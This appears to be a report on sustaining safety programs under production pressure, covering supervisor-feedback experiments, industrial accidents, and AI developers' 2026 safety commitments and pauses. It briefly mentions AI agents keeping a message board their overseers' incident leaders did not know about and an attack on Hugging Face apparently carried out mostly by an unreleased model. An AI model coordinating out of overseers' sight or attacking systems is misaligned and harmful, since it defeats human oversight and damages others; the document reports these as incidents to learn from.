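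Students phoned seven to nine workers in every team at random times during the working day. They asked each worker to rate, from 1 to 3, how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their last conversation. For example, Zohar (2014) counts "Take a break if you're tired" as a safety message and "This job must be completed on time" as a speed message.

Each of the 13 supervisors then had a private session of 30 to 45 minutes, where they saw their team's average ratings next to those of other supervisors and chose a target for each rating. Six weeks later they had a second session with new ratings. The program was cheap because graduate students with about an hour's training ran the sessions.

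| Measure | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in conversations (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in conversations (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safe behavior, as workers reported it (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Protection against hazards, as inspectors scored it (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The last row is the most convincing, because the two outside inspectors didn't know which supervisors had received feedback. Workers who had been phoned about safety might well report behaving more safely, which may explain the smaller rise in the comparison group.

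The experiment took place in one company, and the final measurements were taken within two months of the program's end. Zohar and Polachek had planned another round a year later but cancelled it when the company changed owners. They also report an initial teamwork rating of 0.77 on a scale whose lowest value is 1, so the paper contains at least one error.

*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports an earlier experiment that measured injuries. In it, weekly feedback raised the share of supervisors' conversations that touched on safety from 9% to 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly in the 18 groups with feedback and didn't change in 18 comparison groups. Two controlled experiments with similar results are better evidence than most safety programs have, though both concern hazards workers can see.

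Managers may worry that supervisors who talk more about safety will neglect the schedule, and the evidence on this is mixed. Speed ratings at the metal company fell a lot. On Danish building sites, four foremen had eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks, and talk about safety rose without any drop in talk about production or quality, according to EU-OSHA's *Improving Construction Site Safety Through Safety Communication of Foremen*.

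### Executive visits and values workshops

The evidence on executive visits to the workplace is mixed. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) found that a program of visits in 19 randomly chosen hospitals worsened nurses' ratings of performance on average, but that ratings improved where senior managers took responsibility for getting problems fixed. In the trial reported in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005), only the nurses who took part in the walk rounds had more positive attitudes.

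An executive who visits a model-testing team should leave with at least one problem to fix, preferably an easy one, and tell the team when it's fixed. An executive who won't do this probably shouldn't visit.

A values workshop, in which staff discuss principles such as putting safety first, probably achieves little. As Zohar and Polachek point out, almost every company says it values safety, so employees work out its real priorities by watching what their supervisor does when safety and production conflict. Zohar (2016) recommends following leadership workshops with personal feedback to turn the lessons into habits. A developer that has to choose between workshops and feedback should choose feedback.

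### Routines for an AI developer

A briefing before a large training run could take 20 minutes and should include the people who will start the run, watch the alerts and respond if something goes wrong. They would go over what has changed since the last run, what the model could reach if a safeguard failed, and who can stop the run overnight. They should also mention anything odd from earlier runs that nobody has explained. The most junior person could speak first, before hearing what their manager thinks.

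**Teams should hold a debriefing after a release** even if nothing went wrong, whereas a blameless review follows an incident. The team would discuss what surprised them and which warning they nearly missed, then assign each fix an owner and a deadline.

A **pre-mortem** is a meeting in which the team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. Before a release, for example, everyone might imagine that the model had to be withdrawn three months later, spend five minutes writing down why, and then compare answers.

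The evidence for pre-mortems is thin. Collins's *The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. But after the students thought of solutions, confidence rose the most in the pre-mortem group. A release team could similarly list possible failures and quick fixes, then feel more confident in a plan that is no safer, so the test of a pre-mortem is whether the plan changed.

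People could also dismiss objections raised in a pre-mortem as an act, as they can with a devil's advocate. A pre-mortem may do somewhat better because everyone has to join in, so people with sincere doubts can raise them without standing out. Kroll and colleagues want organizations to accept and reward "curmudgeons", their term for habitually critical thinkers, and a pre-mortem makes that behavior normal for everyone for half an hour.

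**Feedback to research leads** would show them how often they put a safety question ahead of a deadline. Some of the survey items already exist in *Measurement and Improvement of Safety Climate* (Zohar, 2024), where workers rate their supervisor on statements such as "Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". A developer would need to make these more specific, for instance by asking what the lead said the last time a test was running late.

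### One feedback cycle

Suppose a research lead has a team of eight. Over three weeks, an interviewer from outside the team contacts each member at three random times and asks about their latest conversation with the lead. In 10 of the 24 conversations, a safety question competed with a deadline, and the lead put the safety question first in 3 of those 10 (30%). The average for the company's other leads is 45%.

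In week four the lead sees these figures in private, along with two examples reworded to hide who gave them. In one, a tester mentioned a strange result and the lead asked whether it could wait until after the launch. The lead sets a target of 60% and decides to begin each Monday meeting with unexplained results rather than the schedule.

The interviewer repeats the process from week seven. This time 12 of the 24 conversations involve a conflict, and the lead puts safety first in 7, or 58%.

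This apparently big improvement rests on small numbers. Even if the lead's habits hadn't changed, chance would produce a rise at least this large nearly one time in five. The figures are enough to start a useful conversation with the lead, but not to decide a bonus. To learn whether the program works, the company would have to pool the results of many leads and compare them with those of leads still waiting for feedback.

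The lead could also learn to say the right things without changing their decisions. The inspectors at the metal company guarded against this by looking at actual working conditions. At an AI developer, a reviewer who doesn't know which leads received feedback could check a sample of test records for odd results that nobody followed up.

### What these programs can and can't fix

All of these routines could plausibly reduce harm when somebody has noticed a problem but the right person hasn't heard about it. Poor handoffs are the clearest case. In July 2026, OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board that other staff had found in June. Staff might have mentioned it in a briefing before the tests restarted, if asked about unexplained behavior in earlier runs. Training can also help junior staff who stay silent because they don't know how to challenge a senior colleague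 or whether anyone wants them to, but it will help much less with people who have seen a colleague punished for speaking up.

The support factors are time, follow-up and managers who back the program. Developers can easily pay for coaches and interviewers, but time is harder to find. The veterans' hospitals closed their operating rooms for a day, whereas an AI research team a month from launch might struggle to free an afternoon. Kroll and colleagues describe a "permanent rush culture" in the technology industry, which would make training inconvenient at any time of year. Teams at AI developers also change quickly, so a team may split up within three months of training together. A developer should therefore make briefings part of normal work and keep the initial training short.

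These practices don't help much with unknown hazards. People can't hand over a warning they never noticed, and a pre-mortem probably wouldn't have predicted the agents' message board. A pre-mortem may help people imagine a few more failures, but nobody should treat the list as complete.

These programs also can't change a launch date that a rival has set. The most relevant evidence comes from a dairy plant where Zohar and Luria gave supervisors feedback every two weeks. Workers were supposed to keep certain doors shut, which meant stopping their carts twice at each doorway. Supervisors talked about safety much more often than before, and unsafe behavior fell overall. Jamming the doors open declined the least, and workers were still doing it about 40% of the time at the end of the study. Zohar and Luria think this was because closing the doors slowed people down the most.

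If a few seconds' delay at a door can weaken the effect of feedback, a launch delay of several weeks could easily cancel it. A research lead who has learned to ask about safety first may still approve a launch if the chief executive wants it out by a set date. Feedback would also have to go to the executives who set the dates, but the metal company experiment covered only the lowest level of management.

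### How to tell within six months that nothing has changed

A developer should start the program in a random half of its teams and decide beforehand what failure would look like. After six months, any of these results would be a bad sign:

- Research leads who received feedback put safety questions first no more often than leads who are still waiting for it.
- Teams with the program catch no more signals in planted-signal drills than the other teams.
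- The company has held 20 briefings and pre-mortems, and none of them led to an extra test, a new safeguard or a delayed run.
- Most of the repairs that teams agreed on in debriefings are overdue.

The last two can show that the routines have become a formality even if the company has too few teams for a good comparison. The drills are a better test of whether staff behave differently, but six months may not include enough drills to detect a small effect. If teams with the program caught 21 of 40 planted signals and the others caught 20 of 40, the result would be compatible with an improvement of up to about 24 percentage points. The company could rule out the 30-point gain it might have hoped for, but not a 10-point gain.

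If the first result is good and the second is bad, leads have probably learned to talk about safety without getting their teams to act on warnings. The company should then stop paying for the interviews and find out what happens to warnings after people raise them.

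## Safety programs under production pressure in other industries

A safety program can pass its six-month review and still weaken in its third year, when the budget shrinks or a deadline gets close. Few researchers have followed programs for that long. More have measured how injuries, or the quality of careful work, change when money or time runs short. Pressure usually makes these outcomes somewhat worse, but the effect depends heavily on how quickly a safety failure costs the company money.

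### How work drifts toward an accident

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the best-known explanation of why safety erodes. It describes everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes broke. Beyond the second, staff can't cope with the workload, and beyond the third, operation is no longer safe.

Staff constantly vary how they do a job in small ways, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push them toward cheaper methods, and they want an easier day, so they look for ways to use less effort. Both pressures are present every day and tend to move the work toward the limit of safe operation, while danger only occasionally gives staff a reason to move away from it.

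Suppose a crew can save half an hour by skipping a daily check, and each skipped check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. Over ten years of 250 working days each, the crew would save 1,250 hours and have a 78% chance of no accident. Most such crews would conclude from experience alone that the check was a waste of time.

Backup safeguards make the drift harder to notice. If a plant has four layers of protection and someone disables one, nothing visible happens. Whether the next shortcut is safe then depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers. Rasmussen cites the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people, each trying to save time or money, had planned the schedule, the cargo, the passenger numbers and the docking procedure, and none could see how their decisions combined.

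In Rasmussen's account, a safety culture campaign works only while it actively counters production pressure, so the struggle for a good culture "will never end". Wider safety margins may not last either, because people tend to use them up. Rasmussen preferred to show staff where the limit is and let them practice working near it. This is good advice for a ferry, whose stability an engineer can calculate, but it is much harder to follow when nobody knows where the limit is.

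Rasmussen drew on investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which can't show how many companies faced the same pressure without drifting. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, but the simulation shows only that the idea is coherent. Testing the idea requires data from many companies, including those that never had a disaster.

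### Earnings forecasts, debt and booms

Investors can punish a company severely for missing a profit forecast. eBay's share price once fell 22% after the company missed by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether more workers get hurt when managers are straining to meet a forecast. They couldn't observe the strain directly, so they compared companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed it or beat it by more.

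UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes data on 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 annual records from individual workplaces. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that just made the earnings forecast and 3.69 at the rest. At a site with 1,000 workers, that is five or six more injuries a year. After Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences between companies, the gap was 5% to 15%.

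Companies that only just met the forecast had more injuries where output per worker had risen or discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, had fallen. The gap was smaller where injuries were more expensive or harder to ignore: in heavily unionized industries, in states with high workers' compensation premiums, and at companies that relied on government contracts and could lose them over a poor safety record.

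A later study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that workplaces headquarters staff can easily reach normally have fewer violations than less accessible ones, but have more when managers are under pressure to meet an earnings forecast, presumably because the visitors then come to ask about output. This casts doubt on relying on executive visits to improve safety.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow. Outside scrutiny from analysts may improve safety, although pressure to meet their earnings forecasts may worsen it.

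A shortage of cash has a similar effect to an earnings target. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched official injury records with company accounts. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was about 5.6% higher. That difference is larger than existing estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

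Debt could be a sign of something else, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore also used three events that suddenly changed the cash flow of some companies but not of similar ones: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the start of the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell when cash flow increased and rose when it decreased. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8% to 12%. A hidden factor could explain one of these results, but hidden factors are unlikely to explain all three.

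Companies can become less safe when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports that injuries and safety violations at US metal mines rose substantially when the world price of a mine's metal rose. Extra cash on its own reduced injuries, but higher prices also made each hour of lost production more expensive, and this second effect was generally stronger.

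These studies support moderate confidence that financial pressure makes workplaces more dangerous, and it typically seems to increase injuries by around a tenth. None of them tracked a safety program, and all of them counted ordinary injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, as BP learned at Texas City.

### Deadlines and scientific races

Since the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before the deadline as at other times. Drugs approved in that window had four to five times the rate of withdrawals or serious safety warnings, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Drugs that missed the deadline had fewer of these problems, even though they were presumably at least as hard to assess.

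The FDA replied that its own figures showed slightly but not significantly more withdrawals among these drugs. Carpenter then admitted some errors but stood by the conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 88 drugs approved near the deadline had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 24%.

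*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines. The link to safety remained in dispute, and *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) challenged it. The evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together is strong, but the evidence that the bunched decisions are worse is much weaker, and the original four- to fivefold figure is too unreliable to quote. The FDA can also meet its deadline by rejecting an application, whereas a company with a launch date would find it harder to decide against launching.

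The closest parallel to a race between research companies is in biology. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. The database includes a score for how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure the quality of each structure separately from the importance of the topic.

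They used facts that scientists knew before starting work on a protein to predict how many citations it would attract, then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the average promising structure was worse than about three quarters of the unpromising ones.

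The result barely changed after allowing for the possibility that important proteins are more complex and so harder to map. The pattern was also weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to map many proteins rather than to publish first. In a survey experiment that Hill and Stein ran in several fields, researchers randomly told that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the race to publish first lowers quality.

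In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), losing a race made a team of these scientists only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. So people will cut back on checks even when the reward for winning is fairly modest.

Later teams restored most of the lost quality, usually by running new experiments that cost about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. That is wasteful, but a bad protein structure can be corrected later, unlike an accident.

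### Nuclear plants that had to compete

From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also generated considerably more electricity.

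The improvement in safety after the reactor sales may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of earlier research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect wasn't statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The two sides disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither found that they made reactors more dangerous. That is still surprising, given what happened to workers at companies trying to meet an earnings forecast.

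The likely reason is that a safety failure at a nuclear plant usually also stops production. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and because fuel is cheap, most of the lost revenue would have been operating profit. A regulated utility could recover its costs through customers' bills, so it had less reason to worry about an outage.

In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) stresses that this depends on a regulator able to shut an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running. An owner also doesn't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits its liability. The owner of a plant that is about to close may skip repairs that won't pay for themselves in time. Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown, only smaller events that are probably correlated with it.

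### BP after Texas City

The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. It found that BP had cut its refineries' fixed costs by 25% a few years before the explosion and had challenged them to cut another 25% for 2005. After the explosion, BP spent more than $1 billion on the refinery. Tony Hayward, who became chief executive in 2007, promised to focus "like a laser" on safe operations.

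The changes were incomplete even at Texas City. In October 2009, the US workplace safety regulator proposed a record $87 million fine, largely because BP hadn't fixed hazards it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP disputed this and later paid about $50 million. The company also cut its costs by more than $4 billion in 2009, which pleased investors.

In April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, causing the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $50 million over budget, and each extra day cost roughly $1 million. On the day of the explosion, visiting executives congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work.

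The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout listed decisions by BP and its contractors that had raised the risk of a blowout. Most of these decisions had saved time. The commission's chief counsel said investigators hadn't found any case of someone consciously choosing money over safety. Each decision looked like sensible engineering to the person who made it, but together they removed most of the protection, as Rasmussen's account would predict.

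BP's reforms also had a gap, because the Baker Panel had examined only US refineries. The people drilling wells belonged to another part of the company and worked on a contractor's rig. At most one division had learned from Texas City, though a reader of BP's annual reports could have believed that the whole company had.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had been hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model, and had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities related to the new system.

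Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. The company created a safety committee on its board, had its engineers report up to the chief engineer, and expanded its system for reporting concerns. These reforms are good on paper, and an AI developer might consider several similar ones.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX shortly after takeoff, but nobody died. Workers at the factory had removed the panel months earlier to repair rivets, and someone put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticized the regulator.

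An expert panel was already at work when the accident happened. A month later, it reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some employees doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them. In September 2025, the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the accident. It also said that a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague, who held delegated authority, to approve an aircraft that didn't meet standards so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule. Safety experts recommend this kind of independent sign-off, but the colleague who held it still had to withstand pressure to meet the schedule.

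The FAA's other response was probably more effective than any fine. After the panel blew off, it limited Boeing to 38 of these aircraft a month and tied increases to measures such as the amount of unfinished work that moved down the production line, so Boeing's managers could raise output only by improving quality. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing's earlier reforms had looked adequate while production was slow, so the hard test of the current ones comes as production speeds up again.

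### A program that lasted

Safety gains can last. Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2010 that the average infection rate in Michigan's intensive care units had fallen from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days before the program to 1.1 about three years after it began. A ten-year follow-up found that rates stayed low through 2013. Ninety of the original 103 units took part in the three-year study. The other 13 may have done worse, and infections were also falling elsewhere, but the reported rates did not rebound.

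Units in the Michigan program kept counting infections and seeing the results, so a ward that became lax would soon have known. Staff also taught newcomers the routine as the normal way to insert a line. The washing and draping took only a few minutes, which rarely conflicts with a hospital's main priorities. The program is therefore good evidence that a safety habit can last for a decade, but weaker evidence that it would last if it seriously conflicted with a hospital's financial interests.

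Alcoa, the aluminum company, came closer to such a conflict. Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive in 1987, told managers to fix any hazard immediately and worry about the budget afterward. Injuries that kept people off work fell from 1.86 per 100 workers a year to about 0.2 by the time he left, and the improvement continued through a slump in aluminum prices in the early 1990s. This evidence comes from one company with an unusually determined leader, there is no comparison group, and managers can manipulate the injury measure. Still, O'Neill's rule addressed the problem Cohn and Wardlaw found, because a plant manager short of cash couldn't save money by postponing a repair.

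### What helped programs survive

The evidence is strongest that companies protect safety when safety failures stop revenue. This explains the nuclear results and why injuries rose less where insurance was expensive or government contracts were at stake. But the loss has to be large and follow small failures quickly. The 737 MAX crashes and Texas City both cost billions, yet neither loss prevented the next accident, because years of ordinary shortcuts had cost nothing. In 2008, Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra to treat central-line infections, but a 2012 study of almost 400 hospitals found no measurable effect, perhaps because so little money was involved.

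**An inspector who can close the site** can impose that kind of loss when the market doesn't. Millstone's owner changed only when it wasn't allowed to restart its reactors. The $87 million fine proposed for BP was about two days of the company's 2009 profit, so BP could easily pay it instead of changing. But the inspector has to know what is happening on the site and has to use the power to intervene. The FAA could have limited Boeing's production long before it did.

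The argument that **peers who share the damage** from an accident improve safety rests more on reasoning than on data. If an accident at one American reactor causes damage beyond its own insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute, with a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. This gives them a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country, and they inspect one another. Oil companies also shared the damage from Deepwater Horizon, because the government halted deepwater drilling for every company for several months. Aircraft makers have much less reason to help each other, since airlines that lose faith in Boeing can order from Airbus.

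**Limits that managers can't trade away** are the most direct answer to drift, because a manager who is late or over budget will compromise on whatever is flexible. BP left managers to decide how to make its 25% cuts, and maintenance was easy to cut. The FDA's deadline fixed the date and may have left care as the flexible part. Boeing's production limit instead fixed quality and let the schedule slip. The evidence is mostly a handful of cases, and a company that sets its own limit can also remove it. But this is the only one of the four conditions that a company can create without waiting for a regulator, an insurer or its competitors.

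## Competition between AI developers and the survival of safety commitments

AI developers meet few of the conditions that have kept safety programs going in other industries. A faulty reactor stops earning money, but a developer whose new model proves dangerous can keep selling the old one. US developers need no license to operate, and they don't share the cost of one another's accidents as reactor owners do. The remaining limits are those each company sets for itself and can remove. A rough calculation shows when a company would have a financial reason to remove them.

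### When a safety program pays for itself

A developer that cared only about money would keep a safety program if:

cut in incident probability × total loss × share of the loss it bears > program cost + (days of delay × loss per day to rivals)

The left side is the company's average savings from the program, and the right side is the program's cost to the company. The total loss includes harm to everyone, but the company bears only part of it, for example through lawsuits and lost customers.

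Suppose a safety program makes a $50 billion accident 2 percentage points less likely, and the developer would bear 20% of the loss. The program saves the developer an expected 0.02 × $50 billion × 0.2 = $200 million. But it costs $50 million to run and delays a launch by 30 days, and each day of delay loses the developer $20 million of business to rivals. The total cost is $650 million, so the developer drops the program. Society would have been better off with it, because it prevents $1 billion of expected damage, and much of the $600 million cost of delay is money that rivals gain.

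The program survives if rivals also delay and the daily loss falls to $4 million, because it then costs only $170 million. It also survives if the developer must bear 70% of the loss, which raises the saving to $700 million.

However, a joint delay is fragile. Suppose there are two such developers, and the other $16 million a day is business that moves from whichever one delays to the one that doesn't. Compared with both dropping the program, the developer's results would be:

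| | Rival keeps the program | Rival drops the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps the program** | Gains $30 million | Loses $450 million |
| **Developer drops the program** | Gains $480 million | No change |

Two competing AI developers may each make more money by dropping a safety program, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both kept it than if both dropped it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the comparison to a slowdown in AI. A promise to slow down together won't last long unless each company can check that the other is keeping it.

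The model leaves out a lot, and the decision is very sensitive to how much a program cuts the probability of an accident, which nobody knows. With the other figures unchanged, the program is worth keeping if it cuts that probability by more than 6.5 percentage points. Two honest executives could easily disagree about whether the true figure is 2 or 7, and the one who wants to launch will tend to believe it's 2.

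The formula also works badly for the worst accidents, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and a catastrophe could leave nobody to sue it. The formula assumes that every day of delay costs the same, although a month's delay might matter much more if the new model would have helped build the next one.

The model omits some factors that favor safety. Executives and staff may care about people they would never have to compensate, and researchers may quit if the company drops a program they value. The model also ignores how rivals might respond to a delay, either by delaying too or by using the time to take the lead.

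### Anthropic's policy revision

Anthropic has publicly explained how competition changed its commitments. In the September 2023 first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

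In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that approach. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most for AI that can automate or greatly speed up research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such AI make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful governments couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and reports reviewed by an outside expert.

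Anthropic calls the cause a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported gave unclear results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest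 requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Anthropic's revision fits the cost model well. The company gave up the promise that could have cost it the most. It says it could afford the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, and it promised to keep them or replace them with something at least as strong.

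Anthropic's argument is plausible but also convenient for the company. Every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and if all of them reason this way, none will ever pause. Still, Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, and rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly weakening a commitment is better than redefining it in this way, because employees and outsiders can see what changed.

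Anthropic also added commitments that depend on its competitors. It will aim to follow the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. A conditional promise is sensible in a prisoner's dilemma, but this one has no effect until someone can establish what the other developers are doing.

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions since February, about one a month. Frequent updates may improve a policy, but they make it harder for a safety lead to tell an impatient executive that the rules are fixed.

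### OpenAI's rival-release clause

OpenAI's framework has a clause for the opposite case, in which a competitor does less. If a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

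These conditions offer some protection. OpenAI can't use the clause to become the least careful developer, and the announcement would alert staff, regulators and the press. But OpenAI itself assesses the overall risk, and the clause doesn't specify how soon the company must tell the public.

The test of overall risk could also allow safeguards to weaken gradually across the industry. Suppose one company releases a model that terrorists could use to design a weapon. A second company could argue that its similar model adds little danger, since terrorists already have the first. A third could then make the same argument about the second. Each argument might be correct, yet the industry would end up with several poorly protected models, and fixing the first would no longer solve the problem.

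Even without the clause, OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore influence a decision without a formal change to the rules. OpenAI should record how much weight the group gave this risk in each decision.

### Investors and internal models

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and within days its market value was around $1 trillion. In its prospectus, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

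Listed companies have to report their results every quarter, and Caskey and Ozel found that workers had more injuries at companies that only just met their earnings forecasts. Their study concerns ordinary workplaces, but pressure to meet a forecast could lead an AI executive to launch early, just as it can lead a factory manager to skip maintenance. Being listed may also help safety a little, because the company has warned its shareholders in writing that its product could be catastrophic, so they have little reason to be surprised when it spends money on preventing that.

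Early evidence of how investors react to delays is limited but mildly encouraging. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Many things can move a share price in one morning, and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Investors may react differently to a delay that lets a rival take Anthropic's customers.

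For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

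The sources are unnamed, and outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree. The report also shows that the companies had so far held these models back. But a company that holds a model back loses sales and still gets a better research assistant, which may help it build an even stronger model. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

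### Delays that companies accepted

Some commitments held in 2026 even though they put developers at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September and shelved one it was about to launch. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

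Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The Straits Times reports that the company moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

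This is better evidence than a pause after an accident, because no emergency forced Anthropic to stop. However, outsiders don't know whether the model would have been ready to train in November anyway, or how much business the company lost. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the industry closely, thinks the record is more mixed. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice.

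These delays show that a leading developer can lose several weeks and remain competitive, but not that it could lose six months, or that a company in fourth place could lose even one month.

### Attempts to slow down together

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

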